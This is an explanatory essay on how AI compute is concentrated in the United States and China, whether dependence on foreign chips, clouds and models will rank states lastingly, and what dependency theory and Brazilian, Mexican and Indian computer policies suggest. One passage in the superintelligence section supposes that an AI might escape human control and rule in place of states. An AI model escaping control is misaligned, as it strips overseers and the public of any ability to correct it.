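# Dependence on foreign computing power: whether it will rank states lastingly, and how dependent states respond

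## Who holds the world's computing power, and what it means to depend on it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it is in the United States, with China a distant second. People in nearly 150 countries use AI (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, 2026), but those two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. They are also the main producer states, meaning states that host developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Nearly all other states are dependent states, which rely on the producers for advanced chips, cloud services or models.

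Scholars and governments disagree about whether this dependence will create a lasting ranking of states. They disagree partly over how to measure it, since a country can host machines it does not own, or own machines it could not replace. They also use "dependence" to describe vulnerability both to brief disruptions and to harm that lasts for years.

### What training and inference require

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. During inference, the finished model responds to users' requests, producing each answer one token at a time.

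As a rule of thumb, engineers count about six operations per parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations to train. Inference requires no corrections, so it takes about 2N operations per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One H100 could do the arithmetic for the answer in half a second but would need about 475 years for the training run. Ten thousand of them could finish the run in under three weeks if very fast links joined them, since they have to exchange corrections continually.

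The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its frontier model Grok 4, roughly eighty times the example above, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A government can therefore run last year's models for far less than it would spend to build new frontier ones. Total inference costs remain high because models run continuously and newer systems that reason at length use many more tokens per request.

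### From chip design to finished model

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the supply chain into four steps. Some companies design AI chips, others manufacture and package them, others install them in data centres, and developers use the resulting compute to build or run AI systems.

In chip design, the American firm Nvidia holds an estimated 88% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) used in AI work, according to TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy*. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC also packages many of the finished chips, joining the processor to stacks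 of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI tracks as a separate critical input. Stages like these are chokepoints because so few actors control them that they can deny supply to everyone else. A rival cannot open a second source quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on new computing capacity because additional factories take years to build.

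The chips then go into data centres, which need large and steady supplies of power and cooling. As of July 2026, companies had more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction, and only three of the top 60 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Some owners keep the machines for their own use, while cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Most governments, universities and firms outside the producer states can get advanced compute only by renting it this way. Three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control roughly 70% of the world market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) control much of the rest (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins 2025, *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*). Developers come next in the chain, followed by the companies that build applications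 on their models.

No state controls every link in the AI supply chain. The United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and Brookings (2026) found concentrated chokepoints at each layer from minerals and energy to data and applications. A country's companies and its territory can also hold different places in the chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records where each country appears. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but operations on Swiss soil account for only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including a stage of chip assembly and testing. The report adds that neither headquarters nor operations in a country amount to control by its government.

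### Location, ownership and use

The same distinction applies to the headline figures on who has the world's compute. Epoch AI, on its page *Geopolitics of AI*, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI based the estimate on customs records and domestic production data, so it counts compute by location, and a machine in Virginia counts as American whoever owns it.

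The American share has been rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. The report also says that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% of the computing power, and attributes the gap to weaker chip models and to American export controls, which require a government licence for advanced chips.

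In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is counted by owner, whereas the similar figure of 72% is counted by location. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden therefore adds only to the 71%, and a Texas cluster owned by a smaller firm adds only to the 72%. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at a standard kind of arithmetic by that of an H100. Google alone holds about 5 million of these, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

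Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power, half of China's share by location. Smuggling explains some of the difference, because the ownership count leaves out chips that reached China in breach of export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of those chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8%, though the wide range makes the exact figure uncertain. Differences in period and method may explain the rest of the gap.

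Neither figure measures who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run models. They rent the rest, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented machines as the cloud company's. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together had access to less than half of world compute at the end of 2025. The rest served other cloud customers and uses such as social media recommendation systems. Researchers in a dependent state may have excellent compute even if the state has no advanced chips on its soil, but their access depends on a contract with a foreign company.

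### Three kinds of host state, three tests of control

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every cloud region (a cluster of data centres serving one area) of the six large American and Chinese cloud companies and noted which Nvidia GPUs customers could rent there. They found cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. China had 27 regions with GPUs, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52.

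The type of chip mattered more than the number of cloud regions. The census team put a state in the "Compute North" if it hosted at least some chips suited to training, which then meant the A100, released in 2020, or the H100. Fifteen countries besides the United States and China qualified, all of them in the Global North except India. Thirteen more formed the "Compute South". They hosted only the V100, released in 2017, which was too slow for training large models but adequate for running many of them. Every other country, including all of the world's poorer ones, had no public cloud compute for AI and belonged to the "Compute Desert".

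Experts whom the team interviewed offered a reason why training gathers in a few places while inference spreads towards users. A developer in Nairobi or Lima can send a training job to an American data centre and lose almost nothing in performance, so cloud companies have little reason to duplicate their best clusters abroad. But people using a voice assistant, which relies on inference, notice the delay when the server is far away.

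The census leaves out Google's TPUs, private clusters and government machines, and it counts regions but not the chips in each, so its results can mislead about individual countries. Finland, for instance, falls into the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. A later round of the Oxford research, which ITPro covered in *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI compute in 33 countries, 24 with machines fit for training and nine with machines fit only for inference. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The first census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The result for Peru's government is much the same whether the cloud companies withdrew those chips or the researchers stopped counting them as AI compute.

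Hosting data centres is only one kind of control over computing power. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A government has jurisdiction over data centres on its territory, so it can inspect them or demand an audit before a training run begins. The owner's home state also has power over them. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world, and Chinese law may have a similar reach. The home state could also order its companies to stop serving a customer. The chip vendor's nationality matters more for the future than the present. If the vendor's government bans further sales, installed chips keep working, but the data centre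 cannot expand or upgrade with that vendor's newer chips.

The Netherlands shows how much the three tests can disagree. It did well on territory in 2023, because two of its four cloud regions offered GPUs and one had H100s, which no other country outside the United States could match. It did badly on ownership, but the census covered only machines belonging to American or Chinese companies, so it could not have detected a Dutch-owned cluster. The census also counted only Nvidia chips, which fell under American export law. Yet the Netherlands is also home to ASML, without which nobody could make those chips, and none of the three tests measures that.

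The Dutch position on ownership is common among dependent states. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them when weighted by investment. This figure is a first approximation from public data, but it suggests that governments that spend heavily to attract data centres, as many do through national AI programmes, may gain jurisdiction over the sites while foreign companies keep the power to shut them down.

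### Dependence as the cost of losing supply

Two older works define "dependence" more exactly. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that ordinary commerce gives one state power over another because the first can interrupt it. The more a country gains from a trading relationship, and the longer and more painful the search for a substitute, the more it will concede to keep that relationship. Differences in size make this dependence unequal. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for between one and two per cent of Germany's, so a break would have been catastrophic for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany.

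In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm a disruption does before the affected state changes its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the state has done what it can to adjust. In their example, two countries that import the same share of their oil suffer equally on the first day of an embargo, but if one can turn to domestic wells at moderate expense, only the other is vulnerable. Power comes from unequal dependence between states, and mostly from unequal vulnerability.

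The same distinction applies to computing power. Reliance on cloud services makes a state sensitive to disruption. On 7 December 2021, a brief, accidental failure at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze banking apps, warehouses and security cameras in the eastern United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use this episode to suggest what a deliberate and sustained denial of service could do abroad. A state's vulnerability depends on what it could do after losing access. Suppose two governments run their tax offices on the same American cloud and lose it on the same morning. One has a modest data centre of its own and staff who can run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and use without the developer's permission. It would have a slower service running after some difficult weeks, while the other government would have no system to move to. If both also lost access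 to new chips, the first government's advantage would shrink each year as its machines aged.

How much a supplier would lose by cutting off a customer also matters. Nvidia would feel the loss of a large customer when demand is weak, but when buyers want more chips than the factories can make, it can sell the same chips to someone else and lose little. CNAS similarly argues that the 2026 shortage gives the United States more leverage. By the same reasoning, some of this leverage would disappear if supply caught up with demand.

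### A lasting hierarchy or a temporary lead

Unequal holdings of computing power create a hierarchy only where some states can set terms that others must accept. The hierarchy lasts if that ability outlives both the technology that created it and the other states' efforts to escape. Dependent states would have to remain vulnerable, in Keohane and Nye's sense, after years of adjustment, and the same few suppliers would have to stay dominant through several generations of chips. Nvidia released the V100, A100 and H100 about three years apart, so a decade is a reasonable minimum for judging whether a hierarchy has lasted. With a temporary lead, the leading states get a capability first and the others get it later, but the leaders cannot use the delay to make the others comply.

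If dependent states always receive each new capability eighteen months late, each particular advantage expires, but the order of the states never changes. Whether that amounts to a hierarchy depends on what the leading states can do in those eighteen months. They could probably do little with a head start in translation software, but they could do a great deal with one in tools that break into other states' computer networks.

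Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two explanations for the American lead. New chips may reach Nvidia's home market first and then spread, in which case the gaps should close with time. Or early demand in the United States may have attracted the best clusters and economies of scale kept them there, in which case the concentration could last, as it has in many other industries. The evidence so far fits both. The number of countries with compute fit for training rose from 17 to 24 between the two Oxford counts, though some of the increase may come from the second count covering more cloud companies. The American share of newly acquired compute also rose over roughly the same years. A state can therefore move from the Compute South to the Compute North while its share of the world's compute falls. Its rank then depends on how much a small stock of chips can do and whether a foreign government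 could take those chips out of service.

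## The case that the ranking will harden

Those who expect the ranking to harden argue that a state that can afford enough advanced chips this year may not be able to in five years. They add that AI now helps its developers build better AI, so a lead may reinforce itself, and that governments with authority over the leading suppliers can hold back any state that comes close.

### The rising price of entry

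Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Few public budgets grow that fast. If a government could just afford a frontier training run at $100 million, and its research budget rose by 5% a year, it would have $128 million to spend five years later. A frontier run would then cost $3.2 billion at the low end of the range and more than $50 billion at the high end.

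Private developers can keep up for longer because they pay for training once and then sell the finished model to customers worldwide. A government that trains a model for its own ministries and firms spreads the same cost over far fewer users. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little existing capability can realistically run models on their own machines and govern how people use them, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

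The cost of entry could stop rising if lenders lose patience. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most commercial frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Even if lending slowed, the leaders would keep the data centres they had already built.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Rising costs would keep the followers behind, and feedback could push them further back. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This difference has little effect on total effort while AI does only a small share of the research. In an invented example, AI's research effort starts at 1% of the human effort and grows twentyfold a year, while the human effort grows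 by 5%. Total effort rises by about a quarter in the first year and quadruples in the second.

The best outside evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the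 current acceleration.

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Some of the speed-up may also have come from a change in technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to models that reason at length. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI assistance contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

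Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes its lead depends partly on know-how that others could copy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A dependent state that wants to know how far behind it is must rely largely on what the leading companies choose to publish.

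Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself in October, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. The two accounts may describe different things, since AI can speed up many tasks while the slowest remaining one still sets the overall pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes that pattern at OpenAI, where researchers were writing code faster and running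 more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to rise by less than those measures. All three companies therefore see AI speeding up parts of their research, but there is an outside estimate of a large overall effect only for Anthropic.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the help that researchers must be getting. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so that

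pace of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

The formula also suggests why automated research would favour states with a lot of compute. If two states have equal numbers of researchers but one has a tenth of the other's compute, the state with less compute does research at √(1/10), or about 32%, of the leader's pace. If AI does the researchers' work, the number of researchers each state can run also depends on its compute, so the second state's labour also falls to a tenth of the leader's, and its pace falls to 10%. Human talent, in which it might have matched the leader, no longer helps it. Cotra applies the formula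 to a company rather than to states, and the equal weights are a simplification, but the direction of the effect holds as long as AI researchers need chips.

A follower can rent the leader's AI and use it for its own research, but that narrows the gap only if the leader sells models as good as those it uses itself. METR's data covered unreleased as well as released models, and the gains Anthropic's staff report come from internal ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If that holds, even a few months' delay before release will set followers back further than it used to.

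### Control of the hubs

A lead becomes a hierarchy when the leading state can use it to set terms for others. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can do this through networks that private firms built for profit. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

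Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil. For both steps, Washington needed a hub that others could not easily replace and laws that let officials give orders to the people running it, but it did not need to own the network. Farrell and Newman stress the second condition, because a government without suitable laws and agencies may be unable to use a hub on its territory.

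The AI supply chain has hubs of this kind in chip design, cloud services and frontier models. Cloud services and models resemble SWIFT most closely, since customers depend on them minute to minute. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances, and cite a US directive of June 2026 as proof. The panopticon effect also applies, because a cloud company knows which customers rent large clusters and for how long, and its home government may be able to demand those records.

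An export ban on chips gives slower leverage than cutting off cloud services or models, because installed machines keep running. A government that wants a quick concession would threaten to cut off services or models, while a chip ban is better suited to keeping a rival behind for years.

### Turning a ratio into a lag

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how scale, feedback and control combine. Suppose a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and both multiply their compute by g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where gᵗ = R, so

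t = ln R / ln g.

With R = 10 and g = 2.5, the lag is about 2.5 years, and it stays constant as long as the leader and the follower both keep growing at that rate. The absolute gap, however, widens. If the leader starts with 100 units of compute and the follower with 10, the gap grows from 90 units to nearly 8,800 in five years.

The result changes if the leader and the follower grow at different rates. Feedback could raise the leader's rate by attracting more investment, and export controls could lower the follower's. In the table, the lag is the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has at that date.

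| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Ratio now | Ratio after 5 years | Lag now | Lag after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 10 | 10 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 10 | 25 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2.5× | 3× | 10 | 4 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.25× | 1.25× | 10 | 10 | 10.3 years | 10.3 years |

When the leader grows at 3× and the follower at 2.5×, the lag lengthens by about a fifth of a year every year, without limit. Even a follower that outgrows the leader by the same margin needs more than twelve years to catch up.

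The least intuitive result is in the last row, where a general slowdown lengthens followers' lag because they need more years to multiply their compute by ten. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects such a slowdown. World AI compute used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. The forecast has it growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because the supply of lithography machines limits chip production. By then Europe would hold about 5% of the total and the United States a bit less than 70%, a ratio of roughly fourteen. At 1.25-fold annual growth, Europe would need almost twelve years to reach the American level of 2031, compared with a little over three at today's rate.

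### Superintelligence and a world with a ruler

Scholars of international relations call the system of states anarchic because states have no ruler above them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy if it had a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They mean that such a state could impose its will on other great powers, including those with nuclear weapons, which is a much greater power than setting the terms on which others rent chips.

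Nuclear weapons protect a weaker state as long as enough of them would survive an attack to strike back. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who worry that superintelligence could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would leave the weaker state without its deterrent. A short lead in AI might be enough to gain such an advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that advanced AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, the 2.5-year lag in the example would equal 25 years of progress at the old pace. A state that used that lead to stop others from building superintelligence could make its position permanent.

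Rendall and colleagues also report reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other writers expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. Sceptics of very fast growth add that inventions still have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. The ruler might also not be a state, since the AI might escape human control and rule instead. This is one of Rendall and colleagues' reasons for opposing a race. For dependent states, the scenario makes the American and Chinese lead matter more, but it requires a technology that nobody has built yet.

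### Assumptions behind the case

The calculation above assumes that capability follows compute, but chips are only part of what makes models better. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of given performance by about a factor of three each year. They also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the initial training add another factor of three. If both kinds of improvement spread freely, a follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year even if it buys no more chips. With chip growth included, the growth rate becomes 2.5 × 9 = 22.5, and the formula gives a lag of about nine months instead of 2.5 years. The leader gains equally, so the ratio stays at ten, but the follower reaches any given capability much sooner. The case for hardening is therefore stronger if companies can keep their methods secret, as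 Anthropic tried to do with its redactions.

For the ranking to harden, leads of months must also matter, and in hacking they seem to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that simulated an attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. A state eighteen months behind would have had almost nothing while the leader had a cheap and useful tool. But the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A follower can fix many of these weaknesses without a frontier model of its own.

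The last assumption is that producer states and their firms act together. Anthropic keeps secrets to stop competitors from catching up, and those competitors include other American firms such as Google and OpenAI. American companies also want foreign customers, so Washington has to overrule them to ration access, as it did in June 2026. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba release open-weight models that foreigners can download and keep, and Washington cannot stop Beijing from letting Chinese firms supply the states that the United States cuts off.

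## What dependency theory predicts, and how earlier computer industries bear it out

Dependency theory attributes the gap between rich and poor economies to the trade and investment that link them. Economists and sociologists in Latin America developed it from the late 1940s, when most of the region had been politically independent for over a century but still exported mainly food and raw materials. The argument that the ranking of states by computing power will grow more fixed rests on the price of chips and the speed of research, so a state with enough money could in principle buy a higher rank. But a dependency theorist would expect even a state with many data centres to remain subordinate as long as foreigners own the technology and collect the profits.

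Dependency theorists never agreed on how much dependence limits a country's development. Gabriel Palma's survey *Dependency* describes some writers who thought development impossible within the world capitalist system and others who drew a practical strategy from the same analysis. The earlier computer industries of Brazil, India, South Korea and Taiwan help to decide between these views, because all four began with foreign technology and then took different routes.

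### Who keeps the gains from technical progress

The oldest version of the theory, the Prebisch-Singer thesis, holds that the terms of trade worsen over the long run for countries that sell raw materials and buy manufactured goods. The terms of trade are the quantity of imports a country can buy with a given quantity of exports. According to Toye and Toye's *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer both published the thesis in English in May 1950.

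In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) called the industrial economies the centre and the exporters of raw materials the periphery. Using British import and export prices, he found that a given quantity of raw materials in the 1930s bought only about 63% of the manufactures it had bought in the late 1870s. Productivity had risen faster in industry than in farming and mining, so he had reason to expect manufactures to become relatively cheaper.

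He illustrated the result with an example. Suppose productivity rises by 20% in raw materials and 60% in industry, and each contributes half of the finished product. If prices fell in step with costs, both groups of producers could buy 40% more finished goods. Suppose instead that incomes rise by 20% in raw materials and 80% in industry. Finished goods then cost about 7% more than before, so raw-material producers can buy only 12% more of them, while industrial producers can buy 68% more. Because the periphery's gain is smaller than its 20% rise in productivity, it has passed on some of its progress to the centre.

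Prebisch thought that booms and slumps produced this result. Unions in the industrial countries win higher wages in a boom and resist cuts in the slump that follows, so the pressure to lower costs falls on suppliers of raw materials, whose workers are less organised. His remedy was for Latin America to industrialise without seeking self-sufficiency. It still needed exports to pay for machinery, and he warned that neighbouring countries were wasting effort by each attempting the same industries.

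The price data had weaknesses, some of which Prebisch acknowledged. They did not reflect improvements in the quality of manufactures, and British import prices included shipping, which became much cheaper over the period. Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang built a better series in 1988 and still found a decline of roughly half a per cent a year between 1900 and 1986. A boom in one commodity can hide such a slow decline for decades.

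### Growth without control

The economist Andre Gunder Frank took a much harder line in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966). He argued that poor countries' links to rich economies had made them poor, and that they could now develop only by escaping most of those links. They were not, in his view, at an early stage of the path that rich countries had taken. His main evidence was Brazil, where one region after another had boomed as an exporter and decayed when foreign demand shifted elsewhere. São Paulo built up its industry during the world wars and the Great Depression, when Brazil's links to rich economies were weak. Frank expected foreign capital to regain control there and the rest of Brazil to get poorer.

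Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, thought Frank had misread what foreign companies were doing. In a 1972 article, *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, he pointed out that they no longer came mainly for minerals and crops. Between 1929 and 1968, manufacturing rose from 24% to 69% of American direct investment in Brazil, and from 1% to 68% in Mexico. A company that makes cars for Brazilians needs some Brazilians to be prosperous, so dependence and growth can go together.

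Control stayed abroad because the technology did. Local factories bought their machinery and designs from the advanced economies, chiefly the United States. When governments limited the profits that foreign companies could send home, the companies sent licence fees and royalties instead. The host countries also supplied much of the capital. According to figures Cardoso reproduced, only 22% of the money for American manufacturing investment in Latin America between 1957 and 1965 came from the United States. The rest was reinvested profit and funds raised locally or in third countries.

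In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1979; Spanish original 1969), Cardoso and Faletto looked for dependence among the groups inside the host country that benefit from it. They also distinguished industrial growth from the power to make decisions. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make their own capital goods though foreigners controlled much of their industry, while Yugoslavia and Cuba had gained some freedom of decision without becoming rich. In *Dependent Development* (1979), Evans found a "triple alliance" in Brazil of multinational companies, state enterprises and local private firms, which needed one another even as they quarrelled over their shares.

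Applied to compute, the three versions lead to different expectations.

| Version | Who earns the profits | What the dependent state supplies | Who gains at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebisch and Singer | Producers of chips and models, whose incomes outpace their productivity | Minerals, power and data, on worsening terms | Exporters, but less each decade |
| Frank | Foreign companies, which drain the host of capital | Cheap land, power and labour, until demand moves elsewhere | A small elite, while other regions decline |
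| Cardoso, Faletto and Evans | Mostly foreign companies, with a share for partners | Sites, customers and much of the finance | State firms, local investors and skilled staff in the foreign-linked sector |

Prebisch assumed that the centre keeps its gains because prices do not fall when costs do. Compute fits this assumption badly in one respect, since running a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Building a frontier model, however, gets more expensive, so the terms of trade are improving for states that only want to use AI and worsening for those that want to catch up.

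Profits along the supply chain follow the theory more closely, since designers keep a far larger share of their revenue than assemblers. In the companies' accounts for 2024 or the nearest financial year, Nvidia had about 75% of its revenue left after direct production costs, TSMC about 56%, and Hon Hai, which assembles many AI servers, about 6%. But TSMC and Hon Hai are both Taiwanese, so a country's place in the ranking depends on which stages its firms have reached.

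### Brazil reserves its market

Brazil began to reserve its small-computer market for domestic firms in the 1970s, and in 1984 Congress put the policy into law for eight years. The Informatics Law restricted imports and sales of foreign hardware and software. Eiras (2025) describes its aim as an entirely national microcomputer industry.

At first the policy seemed to work. SUNS (1986), a trade news bulletin, reported that annual sales in Brazil had grown from $200 million in 1978 to $2.3 billion, while the share coming from the United States had dropped from 95% to 50%. Brazil had become one of the world's larger makers of microcomputers.

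Brazilian buyers paid heavily for this. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, compared the prices of Brazilian and foreign machines with the same computing power. They used a hedonic method, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but they reached a given combination of price and performance three to five years after foreign ones. The loss to buyers, such as banks, factories and schools, was close to 20% of the country's spending on microcomputers.

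The money did not buy much independence either. In a history of the policy, Seward describes an industry whose products were almost all copies of IBM's personal computer, running software that was often smuggled or pirated. Companies that did serious research lost sales to rivals that smuggled components. Critics accused the government of moving too slowly on a promise to spend 2% of national output on research. By early 1987 Colonel Edison Dytz, one of the law's architects, was attacking the policy he had defended.

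The United States also threatened to retaliate against Brazilian exports, especially shoes and clothing. Brazil could reserve its computer market for Brazilian firms, but its shoemakers still needed American customers. A state that shuts out foreign cloud companies today could face similar pressure through unrelated exports, such as cars or fruit.

President Fernando Collor began to dismantle the market reserve in 1990. Prices fell as foreign companies arrived, and most Brazilian computer makers could not survive on their own. The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel* (1994) cited critics who said that employment in the industry had dropped by 55% and that Brazilian-controlled research had almost disappeared. The protected years were the nearest thing to Frank's remedy, yet Brazilian firms spent most of them copying American designs. Frank could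 still take the industry's collapse as proof that foreign capital always returns.

Mexico chose to bargain with foreign computer companies, but its gains did not last either. Theorists of the "obsolescing bargain" expect a host government's position to improve once a foreign company has sunk money into a mine or factory it cannot move. But Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* found that both countries became more dependent on foreign capital again, partly because computer technology changed so fast. A mine keeps its value for decades, whereas a government that seizes a computer plant soon needs the owner's next design. An AI data centre is more like the computer plant, because its equipment also becomes outdated quickly.

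### India, IBM and the number of suppliers

India could bargain at a better time. In the 1960s IBM supplied most of the country's computers, many of them refurbished old models that it leased out. The Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 required most foreign companies to reduce their holdings in Indian subsidiaries to 40%. IBM insisted on full ownership and left in 1978, while its British rival ICL accepted the limit.

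Joseph Grieco examined the dispute in *Between Dependency and Autonomy* (1984) and concluded that India's bargaining position had improved. In the 1960s India had to accept roughly what IBM and ICL offered. During the 1970s, minicomputers and microprocessors brought many new companies into the industry, some willing to sell India components or license their designs. The Indian government had meanwhile created a department of electronics whose staff could judge foreign offers, and a state company, ECIL, that built computers. India could therefore go on computing after IBM left, though the departure was inconvenient. A state firm took over the maintenance of IBM's machines, and private Indian manufacturers such as HCL began to grow.

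Under the policy, Indian users still faced high import duties, long waits for licences and machines well behind those sold abroad. The government relaxed imports from 1984, and IBM returned in 1992 through a joint venture with Tata. Grieco showed that India could choose its terms more freely, but not that the choice made computing cheap. The software exports for which India later became known grew largely by serving foreign customers.

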